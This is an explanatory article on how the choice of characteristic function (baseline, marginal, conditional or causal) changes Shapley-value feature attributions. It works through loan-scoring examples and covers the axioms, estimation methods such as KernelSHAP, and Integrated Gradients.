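# Characteristic functions in Shapley-value feature attribution: how the treatment of missing features changes the explanation

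## What a characteristic function is and why a trained model does not come with one

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number, positive or negative, that measures how much the feature contributed. One of the most widely used approaches, as *MinShap* (2026) notes, computes these numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The rule requires a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features. For a model, v(S) stands for the output when only the features in S are available. Ordinary models do not supply that number, so someone has to construct it, and different constructions give different scores for the same prediction.

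Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, introduce the problem with a loan decision, where the attributions tell how influential each feature was for one specific applicant. Suppose a lender's model uses three features: yearly income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. The score is

score = 300 + 4 × income + 2 × savings − 50 × missed payments.

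An applicant with an income of 60, savings of 10 and one missed payment scores 510. The average applicant has an income of 40, savings of 20 and half a missed payment, and scores 475. An attribution divides the 35-point difference among the three features. A formula this short can be explained without special methods, whereas a real model may consist of thousands of decision trees or millions of weights. But the difficulty with missing features already arises in the short formula.

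### Cooperative games

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players and a characteristic function v. A coalition is any subset of the players, and v(S) is the worth of coalition S. A game with n players has 2^n coalitions, including the empty set and the full set of players.

Lloyd Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) gives a simple example. One player owns a cornfield, and the others are peasants without land. The landlord does not work, and the crop's money value depends only on the number of labourers. A coalition of the landlord and k peasants is therefore worth the value of the crop that k labourers can grow. A coalition without the landlord has no field, so it is worth nothing. These two rules determine v for every coalition.

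Even in this setting, v(S) depends on an assumption about what the players outside S do. Shapley defines it as the amount that S "can assuredly win, regardless of the other players' actions". He warns that this number is too pessimistic when carrying out their worst threats would also hurt the outsiders, and he points to John Harsanyi's modified characteristic function for such cases.

In machine learning, the players are features, and a coalition is a set of features treated as known while the rest are treated as missing. The loan model has eight coalitions. The worth of the full coalition, v(N), is the actual score, 510. The worth of the empty coalition, v(∅), is the score for an applicant about whom nothing is known, and it is the baseline for the explanation. (Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0. Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's worth meets that convention and leaves the differences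 between coalitions unchanged.) A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes in v when the feature joins each coalition that lacks it.

Hiding each feature in turn and watching the output can miss contributions that a comparison of all coalitions reveals. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value alone is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so this method wrongly gives both values a contribution of zero. If both are hidden, and all four pairs of inputs are equally likely, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. So v(∅) = 3/4 and the other three coalitions are worth 1. The difference of 1/4 appears only in the comparison with the empty coalition, and the Shapley value splits it into 1/8 for each input. However, the number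 of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of features, and twenty features already make more than a million.

### What a model outputs when features are missing

The landlord's game comes with a complete v because land and labour determine the crop. A trained model f only maps complete inputs to outputs, so the loan formula has no value for "income 60, savings unknown, missed payments unknown". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values". *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) likewise says it is unclear how a standard classifier should receive partial input, meaning an input that supplies only the features in a coalition.

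For the applicant who earns 60, v({income}) depends on what replaces the missing values for savings and missed payments. Setting both to zero gives 540. Using the averages over all applicants, savings of 20 and half a missed payment, gives 555. A third option is to use the averages among applicants who earn 60, since they tend to be better off in other ways too. If those averages are savings of 30 and 0.2 missed payments, the result is 590. The applicant's actual score is 510, so savings and missed payments together lower the score by 30, 45 or 80 points relative to v({income}). The model is the same in all three calculations, and its training does not determine which one to use.

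Most constructions of v fit a common template:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S holds the applicant's own values for the features in S, X_rest holds random values for the others, and E denotes the average output over those random values. The template leaves the distribution of X_rest open, and that is where the constructions part ways:

- A baseline characteristic function takes the missing values from one fixed reference input, such as an applicant with zeros everywhere.
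- A marginal characteristic function, which many authors call interventional, draws the missing values from background data without regard to the known features.
- A conditional characteristic function, or observational one, draws them from their distribution given the known features, so that an income of 60 changes the likely savings.
- A causal characteristic function lets the missing features respond as a causal graph implies they would if someone set the known ones from outside.

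A developer can also avoid the template by training a model that accepts partial input directly, or a separate model for each coalition, and taking v(S) from its output.

The requirement of explaining f(x) constrains v very little, according to *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025). The paper describes designing an attribution method as choosing a quantity of interest, then a characteristic function, then a rule for sharing. The essential requirement on v is that the full coalition's worth equal the quantity of interest, and the marginal and conditional versions both satisfy it. In the loan case, this requirement fixes only one of v's eight values.

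Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that choosing v is the most significant decision in feature attribution, and that no sharing rule can repair a bad choice. The axioms that single out the Shapley value govern only how coalition values are turned into scores. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the same problem to the use of two functions, the model f that users want to understand and the set function v that the Shapley value operates on. A property that holds for f need not hold for v. This seems right, and it weakens a common defence of Shapley-based explanations, because the uniqueness theorem, though sound, assumes that v has already been chosen.

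Game theorists call v the "characteristic function", while much of the machine-learning literature uses "value function". Other names are "contribution function" and "set function". *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) uses "subset functions" for models that accept any subset of the features.

### Other explanations, with and without v

The Shapley value is one of several ways to summarise a characteristic function. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 existing methods work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Removal techniques include setting features to zero, blurring pixels, averaging over several kinds of distribution, and using generative or separately trained models. Because the three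 choices are largely interchangeable, the researchers could recombine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

One alternative summary is the smallest coalition that suffices to preserve the prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes finding a subset of features that suffices to preserve the output from scoring every feature. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the smallest such subset is the smallest S with v(S) = 1, which Wäldchen and colleagues call a prime implicant explanation.

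Suppose the lender approves every score of 480 or more. The applicant's income and single missed payment are enough for approval, since they give a score of 490 and savings can only raise it. Income alone is not enough, because someone with the same income, two missed payments and no savings would score 440. But this reasoning assumes that missing features can take any possible value, and the choice of v matters as much for approval as it does for scores. If v averages only over people in the lender's data who earn 60, and none of them has missed more than one payment, then income alone is enough.

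Other attribution methods do not need v. Wäldchen and colleagues sort methods for neural networks into those that rely on partial input, those that approximate the model by a linear function near the input, and those that send relevance scores backwards through the network. A gradient map is a linear approximation method that gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature. For the loan model, the slopes are 4 points per thousand of income, 2 per thousand of savings and −50 per missed payment, and calculating them does not require removing any feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer, under a rule that keeps the total constant.

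These categories overlap. LIME fits a simple linear model to the trained model's outputs for altered copies of the input. Wäldchen and colleagues classify it as a linear approximation, while Covert and colleagues classify it as feature removal because its image version replaces patches of the picture with default values.

Some attribution methods that do not use v still need a reference point. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply it to the product of two features, both equal to 1. With the reference (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second changes along the line.

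All the loan calculations so far are local explanations, meaning that they concern one applicant, and v differs between applicants. A global explanation describes which features matter to the model across the whole dataset. It requires defining a coalition's worth differently, for instance as the accuracy of the predictions when only the features in S are available. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, because one list of coefficients describes it everywhere. Complex models have no such summary, but their behaviour around a single input is easier to describe. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives this as the reason general-purpose methods concentrate on single predictions.

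### How the idea reached machine learning

Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to assess what a player can expect from a game. Statisticians later used it globally, to divide a linear regression's goodness of fit among the predictors. They refitted the regression on every subset S of the predictors, so v(S) was simply the goodness of fit of the regression on S.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the approach to individual predictions. Their 2009 version still retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 paper keeps a single classifier and averages its output over all possible values of the missing features, giving each combination equal weight. They justify the equal weights as making no assumption about the prior relevance of feature values, but equal weights do assume that every combination is equally common among applicants. The paper also samples coalitions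 at random instead of enumerating them all. By 2014 they were sampling the missing values from the training data.

Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a family of measures for the influence of inputs on automated decisions in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). They drew each missing feature independently from its own distribution in the data. Their motive was partly legal. In a 2017 Fortune article, Datta cited the coming European right to an explanation of automated decisions and asked how much of a credit denial was due to low income and how much to unpaid loans. Sarpong and Commey credit the work with separating the question about influence from the procedure that estimates the answer.

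Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced SHAP, the framework and software through which most practitioners now encounter Shapley values. It showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form, and it defined v(S) as the expected output given the known features, which is the conditional version. This is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee simplified it in two optional steps. If the features are independent, the conditional average becomes a marginal one. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs is the same as replacing each missing feature with its average, which is a baseline method. For the coalition of income alone, both simplifications give 555 because the loan model is linear, but the conditional definition gives 590 because the features are not independent.

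Later work cites the paper for different characteristic functions. Wäldchen and colleagues cite it for the conditional one, which they call the standard one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites it for the marginal one, which it calls the most common. Both citations are defensible, because the paper's definition is conditional but Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm it introduced, computes the marginal version by default.

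## How Shapley values are built from differences between coalitions

Once a developer has chosen a characteristic function v, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. Each marginal contribution is the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) when i joins a coalition S. Shapley described this average in 1967 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

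### Two forms of the formula

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! = 1.

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the features joining one at a time. There are d! possible orderings. In each of them, feature i adds some amount to the set P of features ahead of it, and the Shapley value is the plain average of those amounts:

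φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ], summed over all orderings

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) shows by a counting argument that the two formulas agree. S is exactly the set of features ahead of i when the members of S come first, in any of |S|! orders, followed by i and then the other d − |S| − 1 features, in any of (d − |S| − 1)! orders. The contribution of i to S therefore appears in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orderings, and that fraction is its weight in the first formula.

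Shapley values give every coalition size from 0 to d − 1 the same total weight, because feature i is equally likely to hold any position in a random ordering. A plain average over all coalitions would put almost all the weight on those containing about half the features, because most coalitions are about that size, as Acharya and de Raaij (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution*. With 100 features, roughly 95% of the coalitions that lack a given feature have between 40 and 59 members, but the Shapley weights give those sizes 20% of the total.

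### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes-or-no features: a permanent job, a degree and a landline. The score starts at 10 points, and the model adds 4 for the job, 2 for the degree, another 4 for having both, and nothing for the landline. An applicant who has all three gets 20 points.

The developer could treat every missing feature as a "no", which gives a baseline characteristic function, or let missing features respond to the known ones, which gives a causal characteristic function. For the causal version, suppose applicants start with none of the three features, getting a degree leads to a permanent job in three cases out of four, and there are no other effects. If only the degree is known, the score is 20 with probability 3/4 and 12 with probability 1/4, an average of 18.

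| Known features | Baseline v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| job | 14 | 14 |
| degree | 12 | 18 |
| landline | 10 | 10 |
| job, degree | 20 | 20 |
| job, landline | 14 | 14 |
| degree, landline | 12 | 18 |
| all three | 20 | 20 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each single feature and 1/3 for joining the other two together. Under the baseline v, the scores are:

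- job: 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 4 + 1/3 × 8 = 6
- degree: 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 6 = 4
- landline: 0, because it never changes v

The six orderings give the same result:

| Ordering | Job adds | Degree adds | Landline adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, degree, landline | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| job, landline, degree | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| landline, job, degree | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| degree, job, landline | 8 | 2 | 0 |
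| degree, landline, job | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| landline, degree, job | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The causal v differs in only two of its eight values, but the job now adds 2 points to a coalition that already contains the degree, and the degree adds 8 points to a coalition without the job. The scores become 3 for the job, 7 for the degree and 0 for the landline. The ranking has reversed, although the model, the applicant, the prediction of 20 and the starting value of 10 are the same.

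### What the axioms determine

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only allocation with four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition lacking both have equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v has a score of zero.
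- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley values satisfy efficiency because the contributions in any single ordering are successive steps from v(∅) to v(N) and therefore sum to v(N) − v(∅). Averaging the contributions over all orderings preserves this sum. The other three properties follow directly from the formula.

To see why no other allocation has all four, it helps to split v into interaction terms, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that its smaller subsets do not account for. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the general formula:

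dividend(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × v(B), summed over all subsets B of A

Under the baseline v, the job alone has a dividend of 4 and the degree alone has a dividend of 2. The pair's dividend is 20 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 4. All other dividends are zero, apart from the starting value of 10. The nonzero dividends are the numbers in the lender's formula.

Each dividend defines its own game, in which a coalition earns the dividend if it includes every feature in A and earns nothing otherwise. The proof in *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) shows how the axioms determine the scores in such a game. Features outside A are null players, so they score zero. Features in A are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same, and by efficiency each score is the dividend divided by the size of A. By linearity, a feature's total score is the sum of its scores across these games, so the axioms allow only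 one score for each feature. The job's score is 4 + 4/2 = 6 and the degree's is 2 + 4/2 = 4.

With the causal v, the same calculation still gives the job a dividend of 4 on its own, but the degree's is now 8 and the pair's is 20 − 14 − 18 + 10 = −2. The pair's dividend is negative even though the model adds a bonus for having both, because the expected score given the degree already includes most of what the job would add. Each feature gets half of the −2, so the Shapley values are 3 for the job and 7 for the degree.

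So the theorem proves that a given v has exactly one allocation with the four properties. It does not help anyone choose between the two columns of the table, since 6, 4 and 0 is the unique answer for one and 3, 7 and 0 is the unique answer for the other. Lundberg and Lee attach this condition to their own uniqueness theorem, which holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for turning coalitions into model inputs. They used conditional expectations for a separate reason, which was that the definition closely matched earlier methods.

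Their version of the theorem, which builds on a 1985 result by Young, uses a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. Moving from the baseline v to the causal v raises the degree's contribution from 2 to 8 in one coalition and leaves it at 6 in the other, so its score rises from 4 to 7. But the model did not change, so the higher score does not mean that the lender has started to reward degrees more.

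### Properties of v and properties of the model

The same gap between v and the model f affects the other axioms. The null-player axiom assigns zero to a feature that never changes v, but a user probably wants zero for any feature the model does not use.

A feature being unused by f and a feature never changing v amount to the same thing if learning the feature's value doesn't change the assumed values of the other features, as in the baseline and marginal constructions. Revealing an unused feature then changes only an input that has no effect on the output, so v does not change. In the conditional and causal constructions, learning one feature can change what the developer assumes about the rest, so v can change even though f does not use the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi give examples in which such a feature has a large score. These examples do not violate the axiom, because its premise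 that the feature never changes v is false.

Symmetry has a similar problem, because two features can play identical roles in f and still contribute differently to v if their missing values come from different distributions. Linearity carries over more easily. If two models take the same features, and the distribution of the missing values does not depend on the model, the v of their sum is the sum of their v's, so the scores add up as well. Efficiency also carries over, since v(N) is the prediction itself, but the total to be divided is v(N) − v(∅), and v(∅) can vary between constructions.

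### Changes to v that leave the scores alone

Adding a constant to every value of v changes no score, because the constant cancels in every difference. Some less obvious changes also leave every score the same. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that the scores depend only on the differences between each coalition's worth and the worth of its complement, the coalition of all the other features. If the worth of S and the worth of its complement rise by the same amount, one increase raises a feature's score and the other lowers it, because the feature belongs to exactly one of the two coalitions. These effects cancel because the factorials in the two weights are the same.

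For instance, suppose we raise v({degree}) from 12 to 18 and v({job, landline}) from 14 to 20 in the baseline v. The scores are still 6, 4 and 0, but the landline now adds 6 points when it joins the job and takes away 6 when it joins the degree. A null player always scores zero, but the landline is not a null player and scores zero only because these contributions cancel.

Linearity also means that averaging several games averages their scores. An equal average of the two characteristic functions gives the job 4.5 and the degree 5.5. If the causal v has weight p in the average, the job scores 6 − 3p and the degree 4 + 3p, so the degree ranks higher once p passes 1/3. The marginal characteristic function is itself an average of baseline functions, one for each row of background data, so its scores are averages of baseline scores. A feature that raises the prediction relative to some background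 rows and lowers it relative to others can therefore have a score near zero.

The difference between two explanations is a set of Shapley values for the game you get by subtracting one characteristic function from the other. In the example, that game is worth 6 for the degree alone, 6 for the degree with the landline, and 0 for every other coalition. Its Shapley values are 3 for the degree, 0 for the landline and −3 for the remaining feature. They sum to zero because the two characteristic functions agree on v(∅) and v(N). Whenever they agree on both, changing the treatment of missing features can only move credit from some features to others.

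### Other ways to share the total

A developer who dislikes the scores could keep v and change the allocation rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of efficient rules. The Weber set consists of the rules that average contributions over orderings with any chosen probabilities, and the Shapley value is the case where all orderings are equally likely. The Harsanyi set consists of the rules that divide each coalition's dividend among its members in any chosen proportions, and the Shapley value is the case where the shares are equal.

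The example shows how far such a change can go. Let q be the probability that the degree comes before the job in the ordering:

| Characteristic function | Job | Degree | Range for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline v | 4 + 4q | 6 − 4q | 4 to 8 |
| Causal v | 4 − 2q | 6 + 2q | 2 to 4 |

The developer can rank either feature first under the baseline v by choosing q, but under the causal v the degree scores at least 6 and the job at most 4, whatever the orderings. Dividing the pair's dividend unequally gives the same ranges. So no rule in either family can restore the original ranking once the developer adopts the causal v.

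Some proposals weight the orderings unequally. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss one by Frye and co-workers that gives up symmetry and uses only orderings that place causes before their effects. In the example, the degree would always come before the job. With the causal v, this gives the degree 8 and the job 2, which suits the aim of crediting the underlying cause. With the baseline v, the same rule has the opposite effect, giving the degree 2 and the job 8.

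Still, the choice of allocation rule matters. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example with the model f = X₁ + X₂ and a third feature, X₃, that the model does not use but that has a correlation of ρ with X₁. The quantity to divide is the variance of the output, and a coalition's worth is the share of that variance it explains. The Shapley value gives X₃ a share of ρ²/4, or 16% if ρ is 0.8. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, gives X₃ nothing and the other two features half each. If one regards the credit to X₃ as a fault, this example qualifies the paper's claim that an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen v. But the second rule can give X₃ nothing only because, under v, X₃ adds nothing to any coalition that contains X₁.

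Linearity is probably the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Acharya and de Raaij consider symmetry and the null-player property easy to justify, but can imagine a reasonable rule without additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom that matters for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user asked about.

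The scores also depend on which features are listed as players. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one feature exactly duplicates another, with a v that treats either copy alone as being as informative as both. If the degree is duplicated in this way, using the baseline values from the table, the job's score rises from 6 to about 6.67. Each copy of the degree scores about 1.67, for a total of about 3.33, where the single feature had 4. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list the second copy will therefore publish different scores for the job, even though the prediction is the same and the copy carries no new information.

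### Computing the scores

The exact formula requires v for all 2^d coalitions, and each value may require many predictions. For example, a marginal characteristic function that averages over 100 background rows requires 100 predictions for most coalitions. Mitchell and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For a linear model and a marginal v, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, equal to its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The loan applicant who scored 510 therefore has attributions of 4 × (60 − 40) = 80 for income, 2 × (10 − 20) = −20 for savings and −50 × (1 − 0.5) = −25 for missed payments. These add up to the 35 points by which the applicant's score exceeds the average. Exact algorithms also exist for ensembles of decision trees,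 and the best known is TreeSHAP.

For other models, the simplest approach is permutation sampling, which draws feature orderings at random and averages each feature's contributions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same ordering can be used for every feature. Starting from v(∅) and adding features one by one takes d + 1 evaluations of v, and each step gives one feature's contribution. The typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

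How many orderings are enough? Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far the average of random draws can stray from its true mean. If a feature's contributions span a range r, the estimate is within ε of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of orderings m satisfies

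m ≥ ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both equal to 0.01 and a range of 1, this gives 26,492 orderings. If the model outputs a probability, a feature can raise it in some coalitions and lower it in others, so contributions can run from −1 to 1. The range is then 2, which requires four times as many orderings, or 105,967.

That guarantee covers one feature. To cover all d features, one can divide the permitted failure probability among them, as *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) does for scoring training examples. For 20 features and a range of 1, the requirement rises to 41,471 orderings, or about 871,000 evaluations of v. Evaluating every coalition would take 1,048,576, so sampling with this guarantee saves very little at this precision. For 100 features, the guarantee requires about 5 million evaluations, while the number of coalitions has 31 digits. The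 bound allows for the worst-case distribution of contributions, and in practice far fewer samples often suffice.

KernelSHAP takes a different route and turns the problem into a regression. It approximates v by an additive function, v(∅) plus one coefficient for each feature in the coalition, and chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error. For a coalition of size s, the weight is

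(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to be exact there and so guarantees efficiency. With these weights and all coalitions included, the best coefficients are the Shapley values. Charnes and co-workers had proved this in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee arrived at the weights while looking for a version of LIME that would satisfy their axioms, which LIME's own heuristic weights do not.

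With three features, all six remaining coalitions have the same weight of 1/3, so the example needs only ordinary least squares. The coefficients must add up to 10, and under that constraint the best coefficient for each feature is the midpoint between what it adds when it joins first and when it joins last. This gives 6 for the job, midway between 4 and 8, and 4 for the degree, midway between 2 and 6. The fitted function gives 16 for the job alone, where v is 14, because an additive function cannot represent the bonus separately and spreads it over both features. With more features, the weights are far from equal. With 10, a single-feature coalition has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

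In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) showed that the estimates converge to the Shapley values but could not show that they are unbiased, so they also derived a provably unbiased version. They ran both versions 250 times on a prediction from a census income dataset. The original had negligible bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original. They also found that the estimates converge faster when each sampled coalition is paired with its complement.

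It was unclear for some years why pairing gave this improvement. The result about complements now explains it, because pairing separates the part of v that determines the scores from the part that cancels. Fumagalli and colleagues used the same idea to build an estimator, OddSHAP, and compared it with ten others on eight tasks, allowing roughly 100 evaluations of v per feature. On a crime dataset with 101 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 for permutation sampling, 0.75 for LeverageSHAP (a refinement of KernelSHAP), and 0.13 for OddSHAP.

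Dividends also show why pairing works. Suppose v has no interactions among three or more features, as in the lender's example. In any ordering, a pair's dividend goes entirely to whichever feature comes later, and in the reversed ordering it goes to the other one. One ordering and its reverse therefore give the exact scores, here the average of 4 and 8 for the job and of 6 and 2 for the degree. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that, for every v, KernelSHAP with paired samples gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. Gevaert and Saeys found that, for most of the five datasets they tested, scores computed from single-feature and pair terms alone matched ordinary sampled Shapley values with an R² close to 0.9 or higher.

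All these methods take v as given. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on the characteristic function that supplies the regression's targets. For the lender's model, an estimator with a very small error would report 6, 4 and 0 under the baseline v and 3, 7 and 0 under the causal one, and more samples would only make each answer more precise.

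## Filling in missing features from a baseline or from background data

The simplest way to compute v(S) is to fill in the missing features and run the model as usual. Taking the missing values from one fixed reference input gives the baseline characteristic function, while taking them from rows of background data gives the marginal one. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists both among the three most commonly used versions; the third works only for decision trees.

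### A single reference input

Let x be the input that needs explaining and x′ the reference input, or baseline. The baseline characteristic function is

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

The features in S keep their values from x, and all the others take their values from x′. Evaluating each coalition takes one run of the model. The empty coalition has value f(x′) and the full coalition has value f(x), so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). They explain only why the model's output for x differs from its output for x′.

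Sarpong and Commey sum up the role of the reference in the question "Compared to what?" Kumar and colleagues cite social science research that found people also explain events to each other by comparison, saying why one thing happened and not another.

A feature with the same value in the input x and the baseline x′ always scores zero, because swapping one value for the other changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to a rejected loan applicant, who could earn a diploma but can't change their age. If the baseline copies the applicant's values for the features they can't change, only the remaining features can receive nonzero scores.

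Under the lender's formula, score = 300 + 4 × income + 2 × savings − 50 × missed payments, the applicant with an income of 60, savings of 10 and one missed payment scores 510. The lender's best interest rate requires 580. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so the baseline keeps it and describes someone with an income of 70, savings of 25 and one missed payment, who scores exactly 580. The 70-point shortfall divides into −40 for income, −30 for savings and 0 for the missed payment. The missed payment still lowers the applicant's score, but it gets 0 because the baseline includes it too. If the baseline had the same income and savings but no missed payments, its attribution would be −50.

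There is often no obvious choice of baseline. Some language models have a mask token that can stand for a missing word, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally. For pictures, developers often use a black image. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) do this in *BSED* to explain the output of object detectors. They treat black as the absence of information, and they prefer a fixed baseline because averages over a dataset depend heavily on what the dataset contains. But if the detector has found a black car, the car's black pixels match the baseline and score zero under the exact definition.

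Zero is not a valid value for some physical quantities, such as density. For these, *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that approximate physical equations, recommends a mean baseline. However, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a system with many variables is often one that the system never reaches.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that any baseline is acceptable, as long as everyone understands that the scores explain the difference between the input and that baseline. This correctly describes what the scores mean, but the user still has to find a difference worth explaining. Readers also need to know which baseline was used. *OperatorSHAP* advises reporting it with the scores, since scores from different baselines measure different things and need not even be correlated.

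### A uniqueness theorem that starts from the model

The classical uniqueness theorem applies to any given v, so it provides no reason to prefer one construction of v over another. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a version for methods that take a model f, an input x and a baseline x′ and return a score for each feature. Under minor technical conditions, only the Shapley values of the baseline characteristic function satisfy the four classical axioms, restated as properties of f, and two further axioms. The restated null-player axiom, called dummy, gives a score of zero to any feature that f does not depend on. Symmetry requires two features to have equal scores if swapping their values never changes the output of f and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′. The first additional axiom, affine scale invariance, requires that changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from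 Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect the scores. The second, demand monotonicity, requires that if f never decreases when a feature increases, raising that feature's value in x never lowers its score.

The theorem needs these two conditions because features can take many values, whereas a player in a classical game is only present or absent. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the other four conditions.

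The proof converts attribution into cost sharing, an older problem in which several people use a service and split the bill. It uses affine scale invariance to shift and flip each feature so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. It then uses linearity to write f as the difference of two nondecreasing functions. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, and Friedman and Moulin had shown in 1999 that only one method of solving such problems satisfies the axioms.

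This closes the gap between f and v, but the theorem takes the baseline x′ as given, and the axioms hold equally well for every baseline. In the loan example, the theorem supports a score of 0 for the missed payment under one baseline and −50 under another.

The dummy property is useful in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and the model used only three of the ten available features. The baseline method gave the other seven attributions of exactly zero.

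### Integrated Gradients from the same baseline

Integrated Gradients also compares x with x′, but it moves all the features at once along the straight line between them. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1

In words, it is the change in the feature multiplied by the average slope of f in that feature along the line.

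Sundararajan and Najmi compare Baseline Shapley with Integrated Gradients on f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero. The coalition values are 0 for no features, 125 for the first feature alone, 1 for the second alone and 216 for both. In Baseline Shapley, the first feature adds 125 if it joins first and 215 if it joins second, which averages to 170. The second adds 1 or 91, which averages to 46. In Integrated Gradients, the two features have equal slopes at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, so their scores are proportional to their values, 5 and 1. The scores are 180 and 36.

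The two methods are the extreme cases of one procedure, which splits each feature's change into m equal steps and treats every step as a separate player in a Shapley game. With one step per feature, the scores are 170 and 46; with two, 175 and 41; and with ten, 179 and 37. As m grows, they approach 180 and 36.

Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, which replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality. Under that axiom, if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. The Shapley version violates proportionality in the cube example. Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity when f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and the baseline is again zero. At (0.9, 1), it gives the first feature the whole output of 0.9. At (5, 1), it gives the first feature nothing, because the second is smaller all along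 the line from the baseline. Raising the first feature has cut its score from 0.9 to 0, although f never falls when a feature rises. Under the baseline characteristic function, the output is zero unless both features are present, so they split it equally and get 0.45 each at (0.9, 1) and 0.5 each at (5, 1).

Integrated Gradients needs a differentiable model, so it cannot explain an ensemble of decision trees. With a black baseline, it runs the model on dimmed copies of a picture, whereas the Shapley version runs it on mixtures of black and original pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic.

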